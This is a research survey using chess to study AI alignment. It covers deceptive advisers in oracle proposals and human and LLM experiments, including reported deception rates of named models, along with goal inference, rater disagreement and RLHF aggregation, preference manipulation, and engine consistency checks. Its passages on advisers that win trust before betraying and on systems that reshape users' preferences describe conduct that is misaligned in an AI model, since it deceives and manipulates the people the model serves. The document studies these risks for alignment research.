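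The proposal is to train the oracles, the player and the opponent as four programs, since only programs can play the millions of games that training requires. The opponent would train separately and never learn that oracles exist. Miller and colleagues wanted this because people would probably first ask a powerful oracle about the natural world, which doesn't change its behaviour to thwart them. Researchers would then find how low the chance that an oracle is friendly must fall before the player ignores its advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. Researchers would have to treat nearly lost positions with care, because a player with nothing to lose may as well follow any advice.

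Once training is over, people could take the player's place, and both oracles would then need to understand how people see a chess position. The deceptive one needs moves that look good and turn out badly several moves later. For the friendly one, the best move can look absurd to a human player, and a deceptive oracle could use any argument the friendly one might make in its own defence. The friendly oracle may therefore have to recommend a slightly weaker move whose merits the player can see. Hamade's agents also give up some strength for the sake of a weaker player, but they do it to help a partner continue well, whereas a friendly oracle would do it so that the player believes it.

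### When good advice can earn trust

Miller and colleagues use a small game with doors to show when an oracle can prove that it is friendly. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the many others hide nothing. The oracle knows what is behind every door. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice.

Suppose the great prize is worth 100 and the small one 10. A friendly oracle starts by suggesting the door with the great prize. A deceptive oracle could do the same to win the player's trust, but then the player would already have 100, and the most the oracle could do with that trust is keep her from getting another 10. It would lose more than it gained, so only a friendly oracle makes the suggestion. The player can safely follow the second suggestion if she finds the great prize, and should ignore it otherwise. Game theorists call this a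 separating equilibrium, because the two types of oracle behave differently and the player can tell them apart. It requires only that friendly oracles are not too rare.

Now put a trap behind one of the empty doors. It does nothing if she opens that door first, but costs her 1,000 if she opens it second. A deceptive oracle will now happily give away the great prize for a chance to send her into the trap. If both types of oracle start by suggesting the great prize, finding it tells her nothing, and her estimate *p* of the chance that the oracle is friendly stays where it was. Following the second suggestion is worth

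10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above about 99%. With enough doors, opening one at random is worth about zero, so unless she was already almost certain, she should ignore the oracle.

She can't escape the problem by deciding in advance to refuse the second suggestion. If she were sure to refuse it, a deceptive oracle would have no reason to give her the great prize. Finding the prize would then prove again that the oracle was friendly, which would give her good reason to follow the second suggestion. This is why the types cannot stay separate once there is a trap.

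Good advice, then, is a reason to trust an adviser only if a deceiver would lose more by giving it than it would gain from being trusted. Chess lies between the two games. An adviser can suggest twenty sound moves and then one that loses the queen, so early good advice is poor evidence of honesty. But Miller and colleagues point out that a deceiver takes a risk by suggesting sound moves, because they may leave the player in a position she can win without help. The most a trap in chess can do is lose her the game. The stakes outside games can be far higher, so a deceptive adviser there may find it worthwhile to behave well for years.

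Miller and colleagues did not build the oracles. They call the oracle approach to safety only moderately promising and think it would work for a short time at best. They also warn that developers who learn to outsmart a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they can handle a much more powerful system.

### The Deception Chess games

In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried something similar with people in every role except the opponent's. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested the experiment to test whether people could get useful alignment research from AI systems they can't trust. A weak player gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom are secretly trying to make him lose. The advisers aren't allowed to use engines, because they are supposed to explain their own reasoning.

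*Deception Chess*, the organiser's account of the first game, reports that the player, Alex, was rated about 800 to 900 and his three advisers 1500 to 1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com. The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, guessed that it played at about 1200 to 1300. Alex and his advisers discussed each move online in a game that lasted about two and a half hours, and Alex won. Afterwards, he gave a 70% probability that one particular adviser, who was in fact a deceiver, had been the honest one.

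Alex won because he judged the moves and paid less attention to who proposed them. He wrote that he treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided positions that looked risky, even when advisers pressed him to enter them. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one.

Luck played a part too. At move 21 the honest adviser wanted to advance the queen to a central square. One deceiver also thought this was the best move, so he argued against it by inventing a danger that the queen would be trapped. Alex believed him and played something safer. An engine later showed that the danger was real and the safer move was best, so the deceiver had gained Alex's trust by saving him from a serious mistake. Later the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position. Everyone found this suspicious and Alex declined, a small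 example of the friendly oracle's problem, in which sound advice looks like a trick.

The second game had the opposite result. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The opponent was Komodo 10, which Chess.com rates at 1400, though the site overrates its computer players. With time running short, a deceiver urged Max to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max took the rook at once, lost his queen on the next move and was later checkmated. He had been sure that the adviser who urged the capture was lying. He hadn't understood that there were two liars, but when the organiser told him, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

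Alex trusted the wrong adviser but won, while Max identified both liars but lost. A test that only measured how well people spot deceivers would have wrongly ranked Max above Alex.

### What two games can show

One win in two games is consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 99%, so two games are too few to estimate how often people would succeed. Neither player faced the same opponent without advice, but the Elo system allows a rough comparison for Alex. Under Elo, a player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>), which is between 15% and 5% for a gap of 300 to 500 points. If the guessed ratings are right, Alex would probably have lost on his own. But Komodo played badly even for its level and gave away pawns for nothing.

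The participants raised most of the other problems themselves. The organiser worried that the skill gap was too small and that real AI systems would have many more opportunities to deceive. The deceiver whom Alex trusted had planned to be almost entirely honest until late in the game and then betray him, as a deceptive oracle would in the version with the trap. But the game ended sooner than the deceiver expected, and he never got the chance. He thought 15 more moves might well have been enough, and that he had played too badly for anyone to learn much about a superhuman deceiver from the result.

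The gap in skill was wider in the second game, and the honest adviser struggled to make his case. Max could follow an argument only one or two moves ahead, so the advisers had to appeal to general principles, which a deceiver can do just as easily. Max also got confused about chess notation and once played a move that nobody had suggested. The organiser considered this a flaw in the test. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who take advice about AI will also be confused, and that preventing such errors is part of an honest adviser's job.

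A more basic objection is that chess makes honesty too easy to demonstrate. With enough time, advisers who disagree can play the position out. One gives a move, the other gives the best reply, and after a few turns the player sees who has lost a piece. The organiser considered limiting how often advisers could answer each other, but another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between exchanging arguments and playing the game. Playing out a disagreement works because chess has complete rules, a closed world and a result that is easy to check. Two advisers who disagree about a merger can't try it out first, and people may still dispute who was right many years later.

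One alternative to full games is to use single positions and fixed arguments. *AI debate*, a follow-up from the same month, invited readers to judge written debates between two imaginary AI advisers, preferably without moving the pieces. The organiser later wrote that the series of full games never went beyond two games.

### Larger experiments on deceptive advice

The largest recent chess experiment on deceptive advisers used language models in every role. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, had groups of four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discuss and vote on each move against a Stockfish opponent rated 2200. Stockfish also supplied the four options for each move. The researchers ran 14 conditions of 20 games each and recorded each group's final lead in centipawns.

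A single agent finished level with the opponent, with a median of 0, and four honest agents finished at +198, about two pawns ahead. When the group included one deceiver of the most effective kind, the median fell to −284.5, a losing position. Replacing an honest agent with one that was merely bad at chess lowered the result only to +91, so most of the damage came from deception rather than poor analysis.

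Le Mercier and colleagues also told some groups that one member might be an imposter. When all members were honest, this warning cut their median advantage from +198 to +46.5, and agents began to accuse each other and sometimes themselves. The researchers call the warning counterproductive. But with the most effective deceiver present, warned groups finished at +145 and unwarned ones at −284.5. If one treats these medians as averages, the warning is worthwhile when more than about a quarter of games include such a deceiver, so whether to warn people about their advisers would depend on how common deception is.

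People seem to face a similar tradeoff. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) gave misleading AI advice to non-experts in an art task, which lowered their accuracy from 51% to 34%, and to professionals in a dermatology task, which lowered theirs from 51% to 44%. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct, because their suspicion led them to reject good advice as well as bad.

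In the proposal by Miller and colleagues, the player knows how likely the oracle is to be deceptive. *Four Bridges* (2026) suggests that this probability would be hard to guess for current AI systems. In a game where one model had information that the others lacked, GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its runs as the informed agent, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 100%. Rates also differed widely between models from the same company, so a user could not have worked them out from the maker's name. The rates are specific to this game and its incentives.

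Having advisers argue with each other may reduce the need to guess. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that, compared with hearing two advisers debate, weak models acting as judges did much worse with a single adviser who defended a wrong answer and slightly better with a single adviser who was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is favourable to debate, but it concerns fields where answers can be verified.

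The chess versions all assume that an adviser wants the player either to win or to lose, and this simplification may matter more than their size. Miller and colleagues suggested a variant in which the deceptive oracle only wants the opponent's queen to be captured at some point in the game. Its advice would often be excellent, because winning a queen usually helps, and would be harmful only when capturing the queen means giving up too much. A financial adviser who earns a commission on every sale has similarly mixed motives, and a client could get good advice from him for a long time without learning what he wants.

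## Theory and preference data on goals that are not given

Chess researchers can assume that every player is trying to win, but an advanced AI system that watches its user to work out what she wants usually has no rulebook that states her goal. Users also disagree with each other, and sometimes with what they themselves wanted a year earlier.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot identify the goal, however much of it is recorded. This is a problem for a seemingly natural extension of the chess research, in which a hospital would record what its nurses do, as Lichess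 records what players do, then infer what the nurses are trying to achieve and build a machine that achieves more of it.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two hidden parts. The reward function *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner *p* turns that reward function into a policy π, and contains all the person's skill, haste and bias. So

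*p*(*R*) = π,

and an observer sees only π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows π completely and can predict what the person would do in any state. Watching her for longer would then add nothing. The observer still has to work out *p* and *R*.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. An observer who has to infer both *p* and *R* from π is like someone who has to name two numbers knowing only that their product is 12.

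Suppose a chess player pushes a pawn and leaves her queen where her opponent can capture it. Her chance of winning is now 5%, but it would have been 60% if she had moved the queen to safety. At least three explanations fit her choice of move.

| Explanation | Reward for saving the queen | Reward for leaving it | How she plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to win but makes mistakes | 0.60 | 0.05 | Overlooks the capture and thinks the pawn move is worth 0.65 |
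| She wants to lose and plans well | −0.60 | −0.05 | Picks the move with the higher reward |
| She has no goal | 0 | 0 | Makes a fixed move in each position |

More games would rule out some of these combinations. If she wins most of the time, she can't be a good planner who wants to lose. But more games can't rule out the goal of losing, because a different planner will always make it fit. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If the fallible player is the pair (*p*, *R*), then the pair (−*p*, −*R*) produces exactly the same moves, since (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The second pair gives the absurd description of a woman who wants to lose but chooses in every position as if she wanted to win, making all the same slips.

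A chess coach assumes that his student is trying to win because he knows why people join chess clubs, which he didn't learn from her moves. The rules define a win, and players in a rated game mostly accept it as their goal. Researchers can therefore hold the goal, *R*, fixed and attribute every bad move to the planner, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg do when they label a move a blunder. Outside games, no rule fixes *R*, so the same method can't separate mistakes from unusual aims.

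Even in chess, the rules define winning but can't make anyone want to win. A father may let his daughter capture his queen because she will enjoy it. Other players try an opening they expect to lose with, or prefer a wild attack to a dull win. Filters like the ones McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used for fast games remove some moves that have little to do with the position, but they can't identify moves made out of kindness.

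Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and must call or fold against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. In this hand the two goals are opposites, yet they lead to the same action. An observer could tell them apart by checking whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that requires knowing what each part of her reasoning stands for, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a short program with labelled variables.

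A machine can't avoid this problem by choosing a cautious compromise. A policy's regret under a given reward function is how much worse it does than the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that any policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. The machine can't exclude that reward function, because behaviour rules none out.

### Why simple explanations do not help

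When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether an observer could do the same here. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

An explanation of the chess player's behavior consists of a planner and a reward function that together produce her policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Two explanations are barely more complex than the policy. One is that she has no goal and just makes these moves. The other is that her only goal is to make exactly the moves she makes, and she achieves it perfectly. An assistant that preferred simple explanations might settle on either, and neither would lead it to warn her about the queen.

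Simplicity also fails to separate a goal from its opposite. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) lengthens the program by only two minus signs, and a difference that small depends more on the programming language than on the player.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that any sensible explanation is much more complex than these useless ones. A sensible explanation has to identify which of a person's habits are errors. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most observers would call that a bias, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that it is one, and people from different cultures disagree about what is rational.

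The conjecture is open to doubt. If a wish to win and a limited view of the board produce the player's moves, then a program that represents both might be the shortest way to generate those moves, and the simplest explanation would be the right one. Physicists look for laws of nature with a similar hope. However, the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to leave an assistant unsure whether to help the player win or lose.

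### Assumptions that could settle the goal

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable, and they think a few simple ones might be enough. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. People also attribute preferences to each other in order to satisfy them, so two attributions can predict someone equally well while only one of them helps her.

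Asking people what they want doesn't strictly escape the theorem, because an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and someone who wanted to lose at chess could lie about it. Few would object to assuming that people mostly answer honestly, but it is less safe to assume that they know the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values, and others in which people reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument.

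A different approach is to learn how people make mistakes from tasks where their goal is known, then use that knowledge where it isn't. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Half of the twelve kinds had random errors added. A neural network used 7,000 mazes with known rewards to learn how each kind planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The researchers measured success by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards and comparing the reward this earned with the maximum possible.

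On average, this method earned 89.5% of the maximum. A network that assumed perfect planning earned 67.0%, and one that assumed good planning with random errors earned 79.7%. A version with no known rewards earned 86.4% when it started from the assumption that people plan nearly perfectly and adjusted from there. Without that starting point it earned 2.6%, which is roughly what one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

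Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the simulated people's moves when the walls changed but the rewards did not. The table gives the results for perfect planners.

| Method | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
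| Network without known rewards, starting from near-perfect planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| The same network without that starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted behaviour best learned almost nothing about the goal, and the one that recovered the goal best was the worst predictor. The accuracy figures have a known weakness, since a square often has several equally good moves and a method can pick a different one from the simulated person. Even so, the results are a clear reason not to treat a high move-matching score as a sign that a program has understood what players want.

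Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. The exact calculation did very well with simulated planners that were perfect, but earned only 8.7% with ones that planned well apart from random errors. Assuming how people plan therefore works better than learning it from data if the assumption is accurate, but can be disastrous if it is wrong. The study used no data from real people, whose biases nobody can list in advance.

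Later theory describes more precisely how wrong an assumption can be before it does damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed three standard models of how people act on their goals. One assumes perfect choices. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person takes action *a* in state *s* with a probability proportional to

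exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q* is the best long-run total that she can get after *a*, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The remaining model assumes that people prefer plans that leave room for error. Even if one of these models is correct, several reward functions fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that this is harmless as long as the machine uses what it learned in the same environment. They also proved that no one can guarantee good results in a new one. For example, a commuter may always take the 7:40 train because it is cheap or because it is quiet. Either explanation gives the right advice until she moves to a city where the cheap train is crowded.

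Skalse and Abate found that the standard models for inferring goals from behavior tolerate some inaccuracies, but that even a small mistake about how heavily a person discounts the future can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. Suppose a woman takes $80 now over $100 in a year. An observer who believes she values next year's money at 90% of today's would expect her to wait, and might conclude that she urgently needs cash. If she actually values it at 75%, the $100 is worth $75 to her today, so she would take the $80 even without an urgent need.

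Errors can also help an observer infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a dangerous hole lies near two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path doesn't show her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more. The observer can learn from this only by knowing that she is an optimist, and chess may be one of the few settings where researchers can measure such biases.

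### Could chess supply a model of human error?

Shah and colleagues had to simulate decisions by people whose goal an observer can safely assume. Chess provides a huge number of real ones, and Maia already learns from them. If *R* is the goal of winning, Maia estimates *p*(*R*), the moves that human planning produces for that goal.

To infer an unknown goal, an observer needs to know what the planner would do with many different goals. Shah and colleagues trained their networks on 7,000 mazes with different rewards, whereas standard chess has only one goal. Maia can't predict how a 1500-rated player would play if she were trying to lose, or to give a child an exciting game. Lichess also hosts antichess, where players win by losing all their pieces. Records of the same people playing both games would show how they plan for a second goal, but antichess also has different capture rules, so the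 change of goal wouldn't account for every difference in their play.

Shah and colleagues also assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, but concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. A player who overlooks backward captures does so because of how pieces move on a board, so a bank could learn little from that mistake about how she will misread a mortgage offer.

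More general patterns have a better chance of carrying over. Researchers could use chess, where an engine can evaluate every move, to test whether people's choices come closer to their goals when they take longer to decide. If so, a machine might treat a person's slower choices as better evidence of what she wants. This would be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It would still need checking outside chess, since someone who thinks for a month about giving to charity may only be finding excuses not to. Neither the chess researchers nor Shah and colleagues have tried this, so its value is unknown.

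### How often people disagree

Companies that train language models mostly rely on human raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to score answers as the raters would, and the company then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires that a single score can represent the raters' combined choices.

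*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of such ratings. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers and four raters for each pair, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each, they disagreed in 24%. These figures leave out cases where all the preferences were slight. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

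When two chess players disagree about a move, an engine can usually show that one of them is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined by hand samples of disagreements between raters in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that most were different, with over 75% involving matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. In one case, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether gold or silver makes a better gift. Factual errors and similar faults played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, though a single disagreement could have several causes.

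*TaP* (2025) is more reassuring, finding that human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time in a test with 300 prompts. This result is closer to that of *Diverging Preferences* than it looks, because *TaP* compares raters two at a time, while *Diverging Preferences* counts a pair of answers as disputed if anyone in the group dissents. Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular answer 88.7% of the time. Two raters will then agree 80% of the time, but four will be unanimous only 62% of the time, leaving 38% of answer pairs in dispute. MultiPref's 39% is similar, although its treatment of ties and slight preferences prevents an exact comparison.

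Language models acting as raters in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. A company that replaced its human raters with models would therefore see less disagreement than there is among its users.

The answers people choose from can also hide their disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Some answers were more religious and traditional, for example, and others more secular. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then scored answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. The models' answers in English were almost all on the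 secular side, and favoured personal autonomy over security. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

A chess player can choose any legal move, so her choice shows what she preferred to every alternative, but a person rating a model's answers can choose only among those she sees. If a grieving person asks for comfort and all four answers are secular, a religious rater's choice reveals nothing about her faith. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, compared with 60% when they asked for four answers that represented diverse values. With the more diverse answers, standard training methods became much better at learning preferences of every kind tested. The researchers collected 233,319 comparisons this way and consider it a practical way to build models that serve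 people with different values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues are also hopeful. They trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and it was better at distinguishing disputed answers from agreed ones. A company could then give each user the style she prefers, or have the model ask what she means. This should work for most of the disagreements they found, because one person can get a short answer while another gets a long one, but it won't help when everyone has to share the same result.

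### When majorities go round in circles

Three sisters who must choose one form of care for their father are in that position. He could stay at home with a carer, move in with one of them, or go to a care home. They rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Own home | Daughter's house | Care home |
| Beth | Daughter's house | Care home | Own home |
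| Clara | Care home | Own home | Daughter's house |

Ana and Clara prefer their father's own home to a daughter's house. Ana and Beth prefer a daughter's house to a care home. But Beth and Clara prefer a care home to his own home. Each sister ranks the options consistently, yet the majority's preferences are circular, so whatever the family chooses, two of the three would prefer another option.

No reward function can represent these majorities, because it would have to score his own home above a daughter's house, a daughter's house above a care home, and a care home above his own home. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever no option beats each of the others by a majority, the majorities contain such a cycle.

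Most reward models nevertheless fit a single score *r* to each answer, and estimate the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* as

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*)</sup>).

This is the Elo formula for chess ratings on a different scale. Chess players can also form a cycle, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, and their ratings will then predict some of the games badly. That does little harm, because the ratings are only used to forecast results. But when a company trains a model to maximise the score, the same simplification determines whose preferences count.

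Combining raters' preferences can be a problem even without a cycle. Suppose 51 raters prefer *A* to *B* to *C*, and 49 prefer *B* to *C* to *A*. A majority prefers *A* to each of the others. But *B* wins 49% of its comparisons with *A* and all of those with *C*, an average of 74.5%, while *A* averages 51%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that standard RLHF follows these averages, so it would favour *B* over the majority's first choice. This isn't obviously a mistake, because *B* is everyone's first or second choice and *A* is the last choice of nearly half the raters. People who design voting systems have long argued about such cases, and developers who use RLHF have taken one side, perhaps without noticing.

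Both papers propose methods that can choose at random. For the sisters' cycle, they would give each option a probability of one third, so that no other plan would beat this random choice by a majority on average. A language model that answers millions of people can vary its responses in this way, so that each view gets a share of them. The sisters, however, would probably not want to choose their father's care at random.

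Cycles may not be common. If three people rank three options at random, majority voting produces a cycle one time in 18, and often less often than that if the people share some values. Ordinary disagreement, where one side loses, is the more frequent problem.

### Preferences that the machine can change

An assistant that talks to a person every day may change what she wants, whereas a chess program can't change what counts as checkmate, however many games it plays. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger, and the assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier or later instruction. If its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that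 soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's state of mind by θ, which covers her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. Her reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> depends on θ, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this at first and rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. His total reward is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three.

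What the system should do depends on whose view counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and the table shows four of them.

| Whose view counts | What the system does | Wider problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead | Ignores any objection he had beforehand |
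| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he was already a believer, in which case it keeps him one | Prevents him from changing his mind for good reasons |
| Every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except doing nothing |

Recommender systems that count each click on a video or post as a success come close to the first row of the table. RLHF resembles the second, since raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then flattery or a confident tone may have influenced them. The last row requires that, for every state of mind θ Bob could reach, the system's policy scores at least as well under *R*<sub>θ</sub> as having no system. This protects him, but it would also rule out a teacher if any possible version of the pupil would have preferred to stay ignorant.

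Making the system plan fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help. Under the rule in the first row, it would stop the system from converting Bob, because converting him is beneficial only from the third step. But clickbait works immediately and annoys people later, so a system that plans one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further may not.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the numbers alone don't show that the earlier Bob is right, even though the system made the later one. The same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, such as that of a teenager who hates piano lessons and is later glad of them. Whether an influence is legitimate depends on facts about it that the reward functions leave out.

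Armstrong and Mindermann's theory raises a related problem. A system may show someone manipulative advertisements, see her buy the product, and conclude that she likes it. They suggest defining manipulation as putting a person in a situation where her choices serve her real goal badly. This requires knowing her real goal, which the observer couldn't find out from her behaviour. The definition also has the uncomfortable consequence that a machine devoted to people's goals could often serve those goals better by taking decisions away from them, since people never pursue their goals perfectly.

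None of the eight answers is satisfactory, but Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People often help friends whose wishes are changing, and they generally do it acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count. Machines might learn to make similar compromises. The comparison is encouraging for an assistant with about as much influence as a friend, but a friend usually can't test thousands of ways to change someone's mind and keep the one that works best.

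## Experiments on checking results and optimising proxies

A machine that tries many options and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick options whose scores are too high. In chess, the damage is limited because the rules decide the result of every game, whatever the scores were. A company that trains a language model on people's ratings has no such result to check the ratings against. Experiments with engines, reward models and coding tests suggest that a score can be right almost all the time and still be misleading once a machine optimises it.

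### Results, tables and estimates

The most reliable verdict in chess is the final result, but it covers the whole game and doesn't show which move decided it.

An endgame tablebase lists every chess position with only a few pieces and records whether each is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under best play. Any move between these positions can therefore be evaluated exactly. If a player moves from a position listed as won for her to one listed as drawn, she has made an error, whatever anyone thinks of the move. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tablebases to study people's mistakes.

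Tablebase results are final, but most positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so researchers rely on an engine's estimate, which may be wrong. These estimates have improved as engines have become stronger. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at about 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692. By the Elo formula, the original would score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18. A later engine may therefore overturn an evaluation that Stockfish gave in 2020.

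### Positions that engines misjudge

Even the latest engines misevaluate some positions that a beginner can understand. A forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, shows a position where White has extra pieces but no way to make progress, and Black can draw by moving his king back and forth. Stockfish scores it as winning for White. It scores it as a draw only after someone plays enough moves for its search to reach the 50-move rule, which ends a game after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

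A commenter on the post explains why nobody has fixed this. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if the new version does at least as well as the old one over a long series of games between them. Blocked positions are rare, and code to recognise them has not added enough strength to justify the complexity. The commenter thinks it would be easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish that handled them correctly. The developers are optimising the engine to win games, so accurate estimates matter to them only as far as they help it win. Researchers who use Stockfish to judge individual moves are using it for a purpose its developers don't directly test.

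Engines also make errors because they save time by searching less deeply into moves that seem unpromising. In Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed position, White can force checkmate. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Stockfish 14 at first put Black ahead by 2.84 pawns and changed this evaluation only after a deeper search. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the checkmate takes 30 plies, but the engine reached a nominal depth of 37 before it found the key move, because that move had seemed unpromising. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning to create new positions, some of which also take Stockfish a long search to solve.

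One remedy is to consult several engines that play differently. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) trained a team of AlphaZero players, rewarding each for visiting positions that the others did not. On five sets of difficult puzzles, the team found more solutions than the ordinary AlphaZero. The most generous scoring counts a puzzle as solved if any member finds the answer, but a user would get that benefit only by already knowing which member was right. The paper also developed ways to choose between the players without knowing the answer, which made the team about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero. A hospital that asked ten programs for a diagnosis would also have to choose between them, but without millions of finished games to learn from.

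### Catching an engine in a contradiction

People can check whether two of a superhuman engine's ratings are compatible, even though they can't directly check either one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with Leela, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. If the rating changes a lot, at least one of the two ratings is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

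| Two positions that should have the same rating | Pairs or sets tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| The same position with the colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

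Large contradictions are rare but can be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move had allowed a checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

These rates are low enough for most of the chess research. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set the threshold for a blunder at 10 percentage points, which is 0.2 on Leela's scale. When Leela's recommended move was played, Leela's rating changed by that much in fewer than 2.6% of positions. The comparison is rough because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish and a different amount of search, but it suggests that the engine mislabels few moves.

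A low error rate is less reassuring when something is looking for the errors. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for contradictions on pawnless boards, it found up to nine times as many as random sampling had.

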